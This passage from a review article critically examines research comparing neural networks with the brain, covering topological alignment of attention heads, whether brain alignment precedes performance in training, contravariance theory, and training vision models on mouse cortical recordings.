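where the sum runs over pairs of nodes in the same group. W_ij is the strength of the link between nodes i and j, k_i is the total strength of all links at node i, and m is the total for the whole graph. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the strength we would expect if links formed at random between nodes with those totals.

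The researchers standardise the five numbers and compare a head's list, h, with a brain network's list, b, by cosine similarity:

s = (b · h) / (‖b‖ ‖h‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores overall size, so if a head departs from the average in the same direction as a brain network but twice as far on every statistic, their similarity is still 1.

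Each head now has seven similarities, one per brain network. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the heads differ most from one another. This first component accounts for 83% of the variation, and similarity to the brain networks generally rises along it. A head's position on this axis, its projection, therefore serves as a single measure of brain-likeness, and a model's score is the sum over all its heads:

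score = Σ (s · u)

Here s is a head's list of seven similarities and u is a vector of length 1 along the first component.

A second component accounts for another 13% of the variation in the seven similarities, so the two together account for nearly all of it. This makes it hard to be confident that a head resembles a particular network, such as the frontoparietal network, even if it is clearly near the brain-like end of the scale.

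### How training affects topological alignment

Chen and colleagues sorted the heads into four clusters, from least to most brain-like. In each category of language model, and in the language parts of multimodal models, between 53% and 89% of heads fell in the most brain-like cluster. Vision models varied much more, and the researchers looked to training to explain this. They counted a head as matched if its similarity to at least one brain network was above 0.8. The table gives the share of matched heads in representative vision models.

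| Model | Training | Matched heads |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, original version | Classify images | 78.5% |
| ViT with AugReg (two models) | Classify heavily altered images | 88.9% and 89.6% |
| DeiT3 | Classify lightly altered images | 47.9% |
| BEiT | Predict a code for hidden parts of an image | 89.6% |
| BEiTv2 | The same, with codes from a teacher model | 97.9% |
| MAE | Redraw the hidden parts pixel by pixel | 0% |
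| DINO | Give consistent outputs for different views of an image | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 | The same, plus a task for individual patches; higher resolution at the end | 0% |
| DINOv3 | Tasks for whole images and patches, plus a constraint on how features relate | 100% |

The first three models differ in data augmentation, which means randomly changing training images so that a model can't rely on superficial details. AugReg blends pairs of images and also rotates, shifts and recolours them. DeiT3's method mainly removes colour, blurs the image or inverts its bright tones, which leaves the layout intact. The researchers suggest that disrupting the whole image makes a model use its overall content, and so produces attention patterns like those of higher-order brain networks. DeiT3's matched heads all resembled either the visual or the limbic network.

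They explain the differences between training tasks in a similar way, arguing that tasks that reward abstraction increase topological alignment and tasks that reward detail reduce it. BEiT, for example, is trained to predict what a hidden region probably shows, while MAE is trained to restore its exact texture.

DINOv2's developers built it as an improvement on DINO, but even with the threshold lowered to 0.6, almost all its matches were with the visual network. The researchers suggest two causes: the added patch-level task, and a final stage of training on images of 518 by 518 pixels instead of 224 by 224. But DINOv3 also has a patch-level task and all its heads matched, so that task can't be enough to cause the drop in matches. Comparing DINOv2 just before and just after the high-resolution stage would test the other explanation. The researchers also note that these changes improved DINOv2's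 performance on detailed tasks such as estimating depth. If the changes also caused the drop, they made the model better at some tasks but less brain-like.

DINOv3's perfect score is consistent with Raugel and colleagues' finding that the model matches cortical activity well, though the two measures have little in common.

Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular use, made very little difference to alignment in vision models or in language models tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines a model's alignment. However, their calculation uses only the positional embeddings and the query and key weights, so it would miss changes in the rest of the model. Since fine-tuning can greatly improve a model at its intended task, performance can probably change a good deal without any visible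 change in topological alignment.

These comparisons use already trained models that differ in several ways at once. The explanations based on global and local processing are reasonable guesses, but the researchers formed them after seeing the results and did not train models to test them.

### The DeiT models and their teacher

Touvron and colleagues introduced DeiT, a vision transformer that learns only from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Its three main sizes are Tiny, Small and Base. Chen and colleagues found that DeiT models were less brain-like than the original ViT, and that the share of matched heads fell with model size, from Tiny to Base. In some other families, larger models were more brain-like.

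The researchers attribute this to distillation. They describe DeiT as trained to copy a convolutional network, whose small filters favour local detail. They argue that DeiT loses some of a transformer's natural ability to combine information from the whole image as it learns to copy this network, and that larger versions lose more because they can copy it more closely.

But Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT both with and without a teacher, and the model list on GitHub offers both kinds for download:

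| Size | Attention heads | ImageNet accuracy without a teacher | With a convolutional teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 36 | 72.2% | 74.5% |
| Small | 72 | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Base | 144 | 81.8% | 83.4% |

Chen and colleagues don't say which versions of DeiT they used. They say the teacher was a ResNet, whereas Touvron and colleagues' standard teacher was a different convolutional network, RegNetY-16GF. Their method includes the distilled models' extra "distillation token" "if present", so it works with either version. They took their models from two public libraries, where the names are easy to confuse. On Hugging Face, *Model card for deit_base_patch16_224.fb_in1k* describes the plain version of DeiT-Base, while *Distilled Data-efficient Image Transformer (base-sized model)* describes the version trained with a convolutional teacher.

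The teacher could explain the result only if the researchers used the distilled versions of DeiT, since the plain versions had no teacher. Even then, it would be one of several possible causes. The original ViT relied on pretraining with far more images than DeiT used. The two also differ in augmentation, but in a way that counts against the researchers' explanation. Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT with image blending and random transformations, the same techniques that supposedly made the AugReg models more brain-like. Either these techniques don't make models more brain-like, or something else in DeiT's training outweighed their effect.

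The grouping of models is also confusing. When comparing scores with accuracy, Chen and colleagues place DeiT with MAE in a "local-reconstructive" category, but DeiT is trained to classify images, as ViT is, not to reconstruct them.

The most direct test would compare the plain and distilled versions of DeiT at each size. Both use the same data, augmentation and basic architecture, and all six models already exist. If the teacher causes the decline, the share of matched heads should fall with size mainly in the distilled models. If it falls just as much in the plain ones, something else in DeiT's design or training must be the cause.

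Touvron and colleagues also trained a DeiT-Base student with another DeiT-Base as its teacher. The teacher's accuracy was 81.8% and the student's was 81.9%. A convolutional teacher with almost the same accuracy, 81.7%, produced a student that reached 82.7%. Comparing the topological alignment of these two students would separate the effect of a convolutional teacher from the effect of having any teacher.

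In the DeiT family, accuracy rises with size while the share of matched heads falls, whichever versions the researchers used. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that better performance doesn't always come with more brain-like attention. Distillation raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points at a fixed size. If it also lowers topological alignment, a sample containing many distilled models could hide a real benefit of brain-like organisation.

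### How distillation changes a student

Some evidence suggests that students acquire more from a teacher than its answers. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared distilled students with independently trained students of the same design. The distilled students tended to base their decisions on the same parts of an image as the teacher. They were also more vulnerable to images altered to fool the teacher. With one pair of convolutional networks, these images fooled the independent student 44% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time.

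In another experiment, they trained a teacher to ignore changes of colour and then distilled it without showing the student any recoloured images. The independent student gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured copy 71% of the time, compared with 82% for the student taught by the standard method. The gain was much smaller in a matched control where the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, which shows that the student acquired this property from that particular teacher and not from distillation in general.

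These results make it plausible that a convolutional teacher could pass on a preference for local detail. However, Ojha and colleagues found that such properties transferred poorly from a transformer to a convolutional network, probably because the two architectures are so different. DeiT has a convolutional teacher and a transformer student, and transfer might be just as difficult in that direction.

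DeiT's classifications suggest that its convolutional teacher had a modest influence. Touvron and colleagues found that the plain DeiT-Base, trained without distillation, and the teacher classified 13.3% of images differently. The distilled DeiT-Base differed from the teacher on 10.2% of images and from the plain DeiT-Base on 10.7%. The researchers think the distilled model probably inherited some of the teacher's inductive bias, but say this is difficult to establish formally. Agreement on classifications is also weak evidence of how attention is organised inside the model.

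*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the internal workings of two language models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and its 6-layer student DistilGPT2, as they completed number sequences such as 1, 2, 3. Both had attention heads that found the numbers, moved that information to the end of the text and helped to produce the next number. The student lacked the teacher's head for detecting similar items, and used one component to do the work of two of the teacher's later ones.

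The student also relied more heavily on each remaining head. Disabling the head that found the numbers reduced the teacher's preference for the right answer over a wrong one by 33%, and the student's by 88%. For the head that helped produce the next number, the reductions were 35% and 78%. Distilled versions of the language models BERT and Llama were also more fragile than their teachers.

Part of this difference must come from size, since DistilGPT2 has about a third fewer parameters than its teacher. Haskins and Adams did not compare it with an equally small model trained without a teacher, so they could not isolate the effect of distillation. They do show that models with similar performance can work differently inside. On the number task, the BERT student came closer to its teacher's performance than the GPT-2 student came to its teacher's, but the BERT student's components matched its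 teacher's less well. None of these studies measured graph statistics, so they do not show whether distillation makes attention patterns less like brain networks.

### What the graph statistics leave out

All five statistics depend only on how the nodes connect, not on what or where the nodes are. Suppose every patch in one head draws mainly on the patches next to it. If we moved the patches to random places but kept the links between them, each patch would draw on others scattered across the picture. The head would do something quite different, but all five statistics would stay the same. A head that matches the brain's visual network therefore need not do anything visual. The statistics also cannot directly confirm that a model processes images globally or locally, the distinction that Chen and colleagues use to explain most of their results.

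Preparing the graphs also loses information. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly has weights that differ only slightly. Rescaling them to range from 0 to 1 makes those differences look as large as the ones in a sharply focused head. Averaging the weights in the two directions then hides whether token A attends to token B or B attends to A.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues added a control for the graphs' size and density, and comparisons with null graphs, which give a baseline score for an arbitrary graph. These checks can rule out uninteresting reasons for a high similarity, but they can't establish that an attention head and a brain network do the same job.

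Many recent models pose another problem because they have no positional embeddings to put into the formula. They use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. For these models the researchers borrowed embeddings from GPT-2 (for language) or ViT-Base (for vision), stretched them to the right length and multiplied them by

k = ((σ_Q + σ_K) / 2) / σ_P

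where σ_Q, σ_K and σ_P are the standard deviations of the query weights, the key weights and the borrowed embeddings. This brings the borrowed numbers to the same scale as the model's own weights, but it doesn't make them meaningful to the model. Two networks that learn separately have no reason to store position in the same way, and the borrowed embeddings leave out the rotation that the model actually uses.

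This substitution could account for some of the most striking findings. Eight families of language models with rotary encoding, including LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, had distributions of heads similar to one another's and to GPT-2's. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared methods of pretraining, but the embeddings for the other eight also came from GPT-2. In multimodal models with rotary encoding, 97% of the heads in the vision part fell in the most brain-like cluster, while the vision parts of the older multimodal models CLIP and BLIP, which have their own embeddings, were centred in a much less brain-like one. The researchers infer that rotary encoding helps a model to combine vision and language. But they also measured the two groups differently, so the borrowed embeddings may explain the gap. They may also explain the perfect match for DINOv3, which uses rotary encoding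 too. The revision includes checks on the surrogate, but the most convincing test would be to give models such as CLIP borrowed embeddings too and see how much their results changed.

### The link to ImageNet accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared the topological alignment scores of 30 vision models with their ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was 0.266 (p = 0.156). If there were no correlation among vision models in general, a sample of 30 would have one at least this far from zero about 16% of the time.

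A confidence interval shows which correlations are compatible with the data. The usual method converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = arctanh(0.266) ≈ 0.273

standard error = 1 / √(30 − 3) ≈ 0.192

95% interval for z = 0.273 ± 1.96 × 0.192, or about −0.10 to 0.65

Converting back gives a 95% interval for r of about −0.10 to 0.57. At the lower end, more brain-like models would be very slightly less accurate, while at the upper end, topological alignment would account for about a third of the variation in accuracy. The interval also includes the 0.53 that Shen and colleagues found for vision models with a different measure of brain-likeness. The data therefore don't show whether a link exists.

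The sample was also too small to detect a weak link reliably. If the true correlation were 0.266, a study of 30 models would find a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time. Researchers usually aim for a probability, called power, of at least 80%, which would take about 109 models here. The actual power would be lower, and the required sample larger, because the calculation treats the models as independent. Several of the 30 are versions of the same design with similar training, so the sample provides less information than 30 unrelated models would.

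In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues drew two conclusions from this result. They wrote that the positive trend "provides empirical support" for the idea that brain-like organisation contributes to performance. They also took the lack of significance to show that the two are distinct, and wrote in the abstract that brain-likeness and performance "are not 'identical twins'". Neither conclusion follows, because a correlation that may be zero is very weak support for a link, and a non-significant result from such a small sample is equally weak evidence that the two are separate. Even a strong correlation would not show that brain-likeness contributes to performance.

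In the revision, Chen and colleagues now report the low power and describe the result as inconclusive. They also changed the paper's title, which now refers to "topological alignment", a more precise term than "brain-likeness" for what they measured.

More models would narrow the interval, but the score would still depend on model size, because it is a sum over heads and larger models have more heads. If the average head in a family has a projection of −0.5, a model with 36 heads scores −18 and one with 144 heads scores −72, although their heads are equally brain-like. The ten vision models with individually reported scores ranged from −198.8 to 8.7, with MAE and DeiT far below zero. For models like these, extra heads lower the score while the extra size usually improves accuracy, which could hide a positive link between brain-likeness and accuracy. In a family with projections above zero,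 size would raise both the score and accuracy, which could suggest a link where none exists.

Dividing each score by the number of heads would remove this effect, and comparing models of equal size would also control for any other effects of size. This flaw doesn't affect the decline in the DeiT family, which the researchers measured by the share of matched heads.

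## Whether brain alignment comes before performance during training

To study how a model comes to resemble the brain, researchers save copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and measure each copy's brain alignment and performance. Comparing finished models can't show how the resemblance developed. Shen and colleagues used checkpoints from two families of models and found that alignment rose before performance. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance, but their data don't show that performance depends on alignment.

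### The correlation across 630 models

Shen and colleagues began with fully trained models. They used 594 vision models with up to 1 billion parameters and 36 language models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. The brain data were fMRI recordings from four people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed a caption for each one.

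The researchers measured alignment with CKA. For each pair of stimuli, i and j, they calculated how similar the model's two activity patterns were:

K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical patterns and approaches 0 for very different ones, with σ setting how quickly it falls. The same calculation for a brain region gives a second table, L. The score is

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

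where HSIC measures how closely the entries of two tables rise and fall together. For each model, the researchers took layers about three-quarters of the way through and averaged the scores of the best-matching 5% of brain regions.

Alignment correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.53 among the vision models, and with the average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at 0.89 among the language models. Alignment thus accounts for about 28% of the variation in performance among the vision models and 79% among the language models.

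Model size is an obvious confound in the language result, because the largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Shen and colleagues report that the vision correlation held for both small and large models, but their main analysis of language models doesn't hold size fixed. They mention two pairs of language models in which both members have the same size and architecture and differ only in fine-tuning. In each pair, the more aligned model also performed better. This is better evidence than the overall correlation, but it comes from only two pairs.

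The people in the scanner were also looking at pictures, not reading. A language model scores well on this test if it treats two captions as similar whenever the photographs they describe evoke similar brain activity. A high score may show that the model and the brain group scenes by meaning in similar ways, but it is weak evidence about how the brain processes language.

### How the researchers established the order

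For the training study, Shen and colleagues trained four sizes of MixNet, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. They also used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They tested Pythia on LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, and PIQA, in which it chooses the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task.

| Models | Brain alignment | Performance |
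|---|---|---|
| MixNet | About 85% of its maximum after 20% of training | Starts to improve after about 5% of training |
| Pythia | Starts to rise at about 1% of training, stable by about 10% | Half of its maximum after about 10% of training |

The researchers inferred the order from these curves. The only statistic they report is the correlation between the two curves, which was 0.98 for one MixNet model and between 0.73 and 0.95 for the Pythia models. A correlation can't show which curve rose first, because it stays the same if we swap them. Almost any two quantities that climb during training will also be highly correlated. A proper test would check whether alignment at one checkpoint predicts later performance better than performance at that checkpoint does, and would repeat the training from several random starting points.

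The landmarks in the table also differ. The Pythia comparison is between the point at which alignment stabilises and the point at which performance is halfway to its maximum. The MixNet comparison is between 85% of the maximum and the first sign of improvement. It would be fairer to compare when each curve had covered half the distance from its starting value to its final value.

Alignment doesn't start at zero. If an untrained network already had half of its maximum alignment, a rise to 85% of the maximum would be only 70% of the possible increase, since (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Accuracy starts near chance, so it has further to rise.

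Whether alignment comes before performance may also depend on which layers researchers score. In the Pythia models, alignment in the middle layers rose during the first 10% of training and then fell somewhat, while alignment in the deepest layers kept rising after that. A researcher who scored only the deepest layers might find that alignment rose only slightly before performance, or not before it at all.

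Even if alignment clearly came before performance during training, that would not show that performance depends on it, because anything a network learns early precedes its later performance. The direct test is to remove the alignment and see what the model loses. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) runs this test, which a later section covers.

### Generic features learned first

Alignment might jump early in training because networks first learn features that are useful for almost any visual task, such as edges, textures and the layout of a scene, and the brain represents these features too. Networks would then spend the rest of training learning to tell apart the categories in their particular task, which would raise accuracy but not alignment.

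The results in *Convolutional neural networks align early in training with neural representations* (Scholte, Smidi and colleagues, 2024) fit this account. The researchers trained five copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (complete passes through the training images). They used RSA to compare checkpoints from training with fMRI and EEG recordings of people looking at photographs. Most of the alignment was in place after one to three epochs, when the networks were still far from their best accuracy. They found no clear relationship between changes in accuracy and changes in alignment after the first epoch.

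In some layers, alignment fell as training went on. The match with EEG activity 80 milliseconds after a picture appeared was highest before any training. A layer's alignment was highest at the end of training in only two of 144 data points. In one of the four blocks of layers, however, alignment mostly kept increasing.

Scholte and colleagues therefore agree with Shen and colleagues that alignment comes early, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If brain-like representations improved performance, we would expect further gains in alignment and performance to occur together. However, the two studies used different networks, brain regions and measures, which may explain why alignment in MixNet kept rising throughout training.

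Part of the early rise may also come from RSA and CKA themselves, because both scores depend mostly on the components of a network's activity that explain the most variation. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* splits the activity of a trained ResNet-50 into such components and traces them back through training. The largest were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some of the smallest did not settle until the last few. Similarity scores can therefore level off while a network is still learning the fine distinctions that improve its accuracy.

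Vision networks also come to resemble each other early in training. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) found that nearly all of the networks' eventual similarity to one another appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy levelled off.

However, alignment with some brain regions takes much longer to develop. In the 2025 version of their DINOv3 study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues measured how long the match with each region took to reach half its final value. The further a region was from V1, the longer this took (a correlation of 0.91), and prefrontal regions took the longest. A single alignment score hides this sequence, and early visual areas can make alignment look complete before it is.

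"Early" also depends on how long training lasts. DINOv3's overall score got halfway to its final value in the first 2% of training, but that 2% involved about 800 million images, roughly seven times as many as each of Scholte and colleagues' networks processed in all 90 epochs.

### Benchmarks that register progress late

Performance may also seem to lag because of how benchmarks are scored. On LAMBADA, a model scores only if its top choice is the correct word. Suppose a model first gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 50,000, and later gives it 1 in 10 but gives a wrong word 2 in 10. Its accuracy on that passage is zero both times, although the correct word has become 5,000 times more likely. The usual training measure, the negative logarithm of the probability, would fall from 10.8 to 2.3.

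AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, suggest this explanation for their finding that alignment emerged before grammatical skill. They also compared alignment with the model's average loss when predicting text, a continuous measure that captures gradual progress. The two were strongly correlated during the first 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, when alignment rose most steeply. So alignment has much less of a lead, if any, over loss than over grammatical skill.

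### Language models that outgrow the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied the same Pythia family as Shen and colleagues, but with brain data better suited to language. They compared eight models, at 34 checkpoints each, with five sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. They focused on the language network, regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond much more to sentences than to lists of non-words. They selected 128 units with the same preference from each model, then used linear regression to predict the brain responses from those units. They tested the predictions on stories or topics that were not used to fit the regression.

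Alignment hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. The models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so alignment stopped growing within the first 3% of training. Larger models followed nearly the same path as smaller ones. Untrained models already had about half the alignment of trained ones, mainly because their architecture combines information from several words.

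The researchers then compared these curves with two kinds of skill. Formal competence is knowing the rules of a language, such as choosing "the keys are" over "the keys is". Functional competence is using language to reason about the world. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, close to the peak in alignment. Functional competence kept growing for the rest of training and tracked alignment significantly less well.

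Shen and colleagues based their claim on two tests, one of which, PIQA, is used by AlKhamissi and colleagues to measure functional competence. The late rise in PIQA scores may therefore reflect a different skill from the one that produces the match with the brain. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports this distinction. As language models train, they come to predict activity in one hemisphere of the brain better than in the other, and the growth of this gap follows formal competence more closely than functional competence.

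Other studies also find that alignment stops growing early. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, were almost as well aligned with the brain as models trained on billions. Further improvements in predicting text didn't increase alignment.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also raise doubts about CKA. On their language data, it gave random token sequences about the same alignment scores as real sentences, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Linear regression had neither problem. Shen and colleagues used different brain data, so their CKA scores may not have the same flaw, but their language curves would be more convincing with a random-text control.

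These results don't rule out a benefit from brain-like organisation. As Shen and colleagues propose, a model might need the representations it shares with the language network before it can learn to reason in words. But once it has them, it can improve a great deal without becoming any more like that network.

A common factor could also drive both alignment and performance. One candidate is a representation's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that this dimension and the match with fMRI rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.96. But in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that finished vision models were more accurate and matched the brain better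 when their activity varied in fewer directions among similar images. The two studies measured different kinds of models, but dimension can't be a simple common cause that works the same way in both. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) links alignment in Pythia to another geometric property, curvature, even after controlling for training progress, and calls for experiments that change the geometry directly.

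### Do capable models converge?

If solving a task produces brain-likeness, networks that solve it should also come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broad version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. A brain that learned about the same world might then develop similar representations.

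Yu and colleagues tested part of this question with vision models. The more accurate models were more similar to each other and also predicted activity in the human visual cortex better. The researchers reduced every model's activity to 300 components before comparing them, so wider models had no advantage from having more units.

Many other studies lack such a correction. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size can inflate similarity scores in two ways. Wider layers produce higher CKA scores by chance, especially when there are few stimuli. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer models, 2,304 for two 48-layer models), so the best pair tends to score higher even if the models are unrelated.

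Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the stimuli in one model so that they no longer matched those in the other, recalculating the score many times, and counting only similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures, but it remained for measures of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Larger models seem to agree increasingly on which items are most alike, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

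The criticism applies only partly to Shen and colleagues. They used thousands of images, which limits the effect of width. They also used a fixed depth, so they didn't have to search for the best pair of layers. They report that nearest-neighbour measures ranked the models in much the same order as CKA did. Still, a shuffled baseline would show how much of the 0.89 correlation comes from model size.

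### Contravariance theory

The strongest argument that hard tasks make networks brain-like is mathematical. Cao and Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so the more any two solutions will have in common. They called this the "contravariance principle". Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn it into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

Layers in two networks can align weakly or strongly. In weak alignment, a linear map (plus a constant) converts one network's activity into the other's, and regression fits this kind of map. In strong alignment, each unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other, identical except perhaps for scale. Units are called axes in the theorems because each unit's activity is one coordinate of the layer's overall pattern.

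Weak alignment doesn't normally imply strong alignment. Suppose two units in network A have inputs z₁ and z₂, while two units in network B have inputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map converts one pair exactly into the other, but no single unit in A matches one in B.

The difference appears at the next step, where many networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit's output therefore has a kink where its input crosses zero. In A, the kinks lie where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and in B, where z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ − z₂ = 0. A linear map can't move a kink, so if the next layers use these outputs, no linear map will convert one network's next layer into the other's. If two networks do match linearly both before and after this step, the units they use must correspond one to one.

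The first theorem turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that A and B have exact weak alignment at two neighbouring layers and A solves the task to a given standard. Then, for the first of those layers,

AxisAlign(A, B) ≥ m / d

AxisAlign is the share of A's units in that layer with an exact counterpart in B, and d is the number of units in A's layer. The number m measures the task's difficulty as the smallest number of units whose kinks a network of that design must use in that layer to solve it. If a task requires a network to use the kinks of 80 out of 100 units, AxisAlign is at least 80 / 100 = 0.8. If an easy task requires only five, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.05.

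A further theorem concerns minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates work that others already do. If two such networks match linearly at their final layer, the match almost always extends back through their earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". Exceptions are so rare that a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being one. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to check whether it favours the exceptions.

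Each assumption limits what the theory implies about brains:

- **A hard task.** Nobody has measured m for a task such as recognising objects or predicting text. Yamins and Nayebi expect m / d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because larger models keep improving, but they recommend testing this by removing units or narrowing layers.
- **A linear match.** The first theorem starts from networks that already match linearly, so it can't explain why they do. Real matches with the brain are also far from exact. The researchers prove versions that allow for small errors, but they haven't calculated how large an error real networks could tolerate.
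- **Minimal networks.** Huang and colleagues changed a vision network's Brain-Score while leaving its answers almost the same, which suggests that trained networks have room to vary that a minimal solution would not.

The theory also concerns two solutions to the same task, but the brain doesn't sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the brain's language network may do only part of what a language model does. This difference in tasks could explain why alignment levels off in both vision and language while performance keeps improving.

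de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for strong alignment in 12 language models. For each brain voxel, they found the single model unit that tracked it best, then checked the match on new passages. They repeated the test after rotating the model's axes, which mixes the units together but leaves all distances between sentences unchanged. If individual units had no special correspondence with the brain, rotation would make no difference. In fact it lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and all 12 models showed a drop in both.

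Individual units therefore have a little in common with the brain, but the best possible rotation matched it much better than the original units did. When de Varda and colleagues compared models with each other, the advantage of the original units was close to zero before training and grew throughout it, which fits the idea that learning the task creates the correspondence. But they measured the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer adds to. Contravariance theory predicts matching units inside the layers but not in the residual stream, so it doesn't explain this result.

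### What follows for designers

If contravariance theory applies to real networks, designers can get brain-like representations without building them in, by training on a sufficiently hard task, ideally one that the brain also has to solve. Brain alignment would then be a useful sign that a network had found a good solution, but increasing alignment further would not improve performance on that task.

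Brain data would be more useful where the theory's guarantee is weak. When a task is easy or a network has many spare units, many solutions perform equally well in training, but some may work better than others on unfamiliar inputs. Brain recordings might help a designer choose among them. Shen and colleagues' curves can't show whether that would work, because their networks were trained only on the task.

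## Training vision models on brain recordings

To test whether brain-likeness improves performance, researchers can train a network on neural recordings as well as on its task, then compare it with a network trained on scrambled recordings. Several groups have done this with vision models since 2019. They measure accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, which is how well a network performs on distorted images. Brain data have repeatedly improved robustness, but one group got about the same benefit without brain data, using a simple comparison of pixels. There is little evidence that brain data improve accuracy on ordinary images, and they sometimes reduce it.

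### Adding brain data to the loss

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make the network more brain-like as well, researchers add a second term:

total loss = task loss + α × neural loss

The neural loss is high when the network's activity differs from the brain's, and α sets how much this loss counts in training. With α at zero, the network learns only its task. If α is too high, the network learns to imitate the brain but does worse at its task, so researchers usually try several values. Machine-learning researchers call an added term like this a regulariser, because it restricts the solutions that training can reach.

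Training can alternate between teaching the network its task on labelled images and matching it to brain recordings on a separate set of images. Researchers can therefore use existing recordings of animals looking at unlabelled pictures. They have also tuned language models on brain recordings, as the next section explains.

Some groups match similarity structures, training the network to treat two images as alike if the brain does. Others use co-training, in which a branch from one of the network's layers learns to predict the recorded activity. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, argue that matching similarities is the stricter method. In co-training, the branch can reweight a layer's features to fit the recordings while the layer itself stays unlike the brain.

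### Mouse cortex

An adversarial image is one altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. One simple method calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

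Random noise and adversarial changes affect people much less than they affect networks, so Li and colleagues expected more brain-like networks to be more robust. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording from thousands of neurons in V1. The responses varied a great deal from one viewing to the next, so the researchers trained a small network to predict them and used its cleaner predictions instead. They then trained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each pair of images that the mice had seen, they added

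neural loss = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

S is the cosine similarity between the two images' activity patterns. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the same difference between network and brain produces a larger loss there. If S is 0.5 in the network and 0.3 in the brain, the loss is about 0.06. If the values are 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is about 0.37.

At the highest noise level, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. On clean images, the network trained with mouse data was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. The researchers also trained one control network on shuffled mouse similarities and another on similarities from VGG-19, an ordinary trained vision network. Both controls became more robust to noise, but less so than the network trained with the real mouse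 data.

The adversarial test followed the same pattern. For each image, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would fool the network, measured by the largest change to any one pixel:

| Training | Median change needed |
|---|---|
| Task only | 0.0025 |
| Task and VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 |
| Task and shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| Task and mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
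| Adversarial training (an earlier study) | 0.029 |

Training with mouse data increased the image change needed to fool the network by 36%, but shuffled data produced more than half of that increase. Adversarial training was more than eight times as effective as the mouse data on this measure, though Li and colleagues note that it protects less well against types of change that weren't included in the training.

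The original recordings improved robustness to noise much less than the predicted responses did. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the variability of the recordings. But the predicted responses came from an artificial network imitating the mouse, and that network may have added some smoothness of its own.

### Monkey cortex

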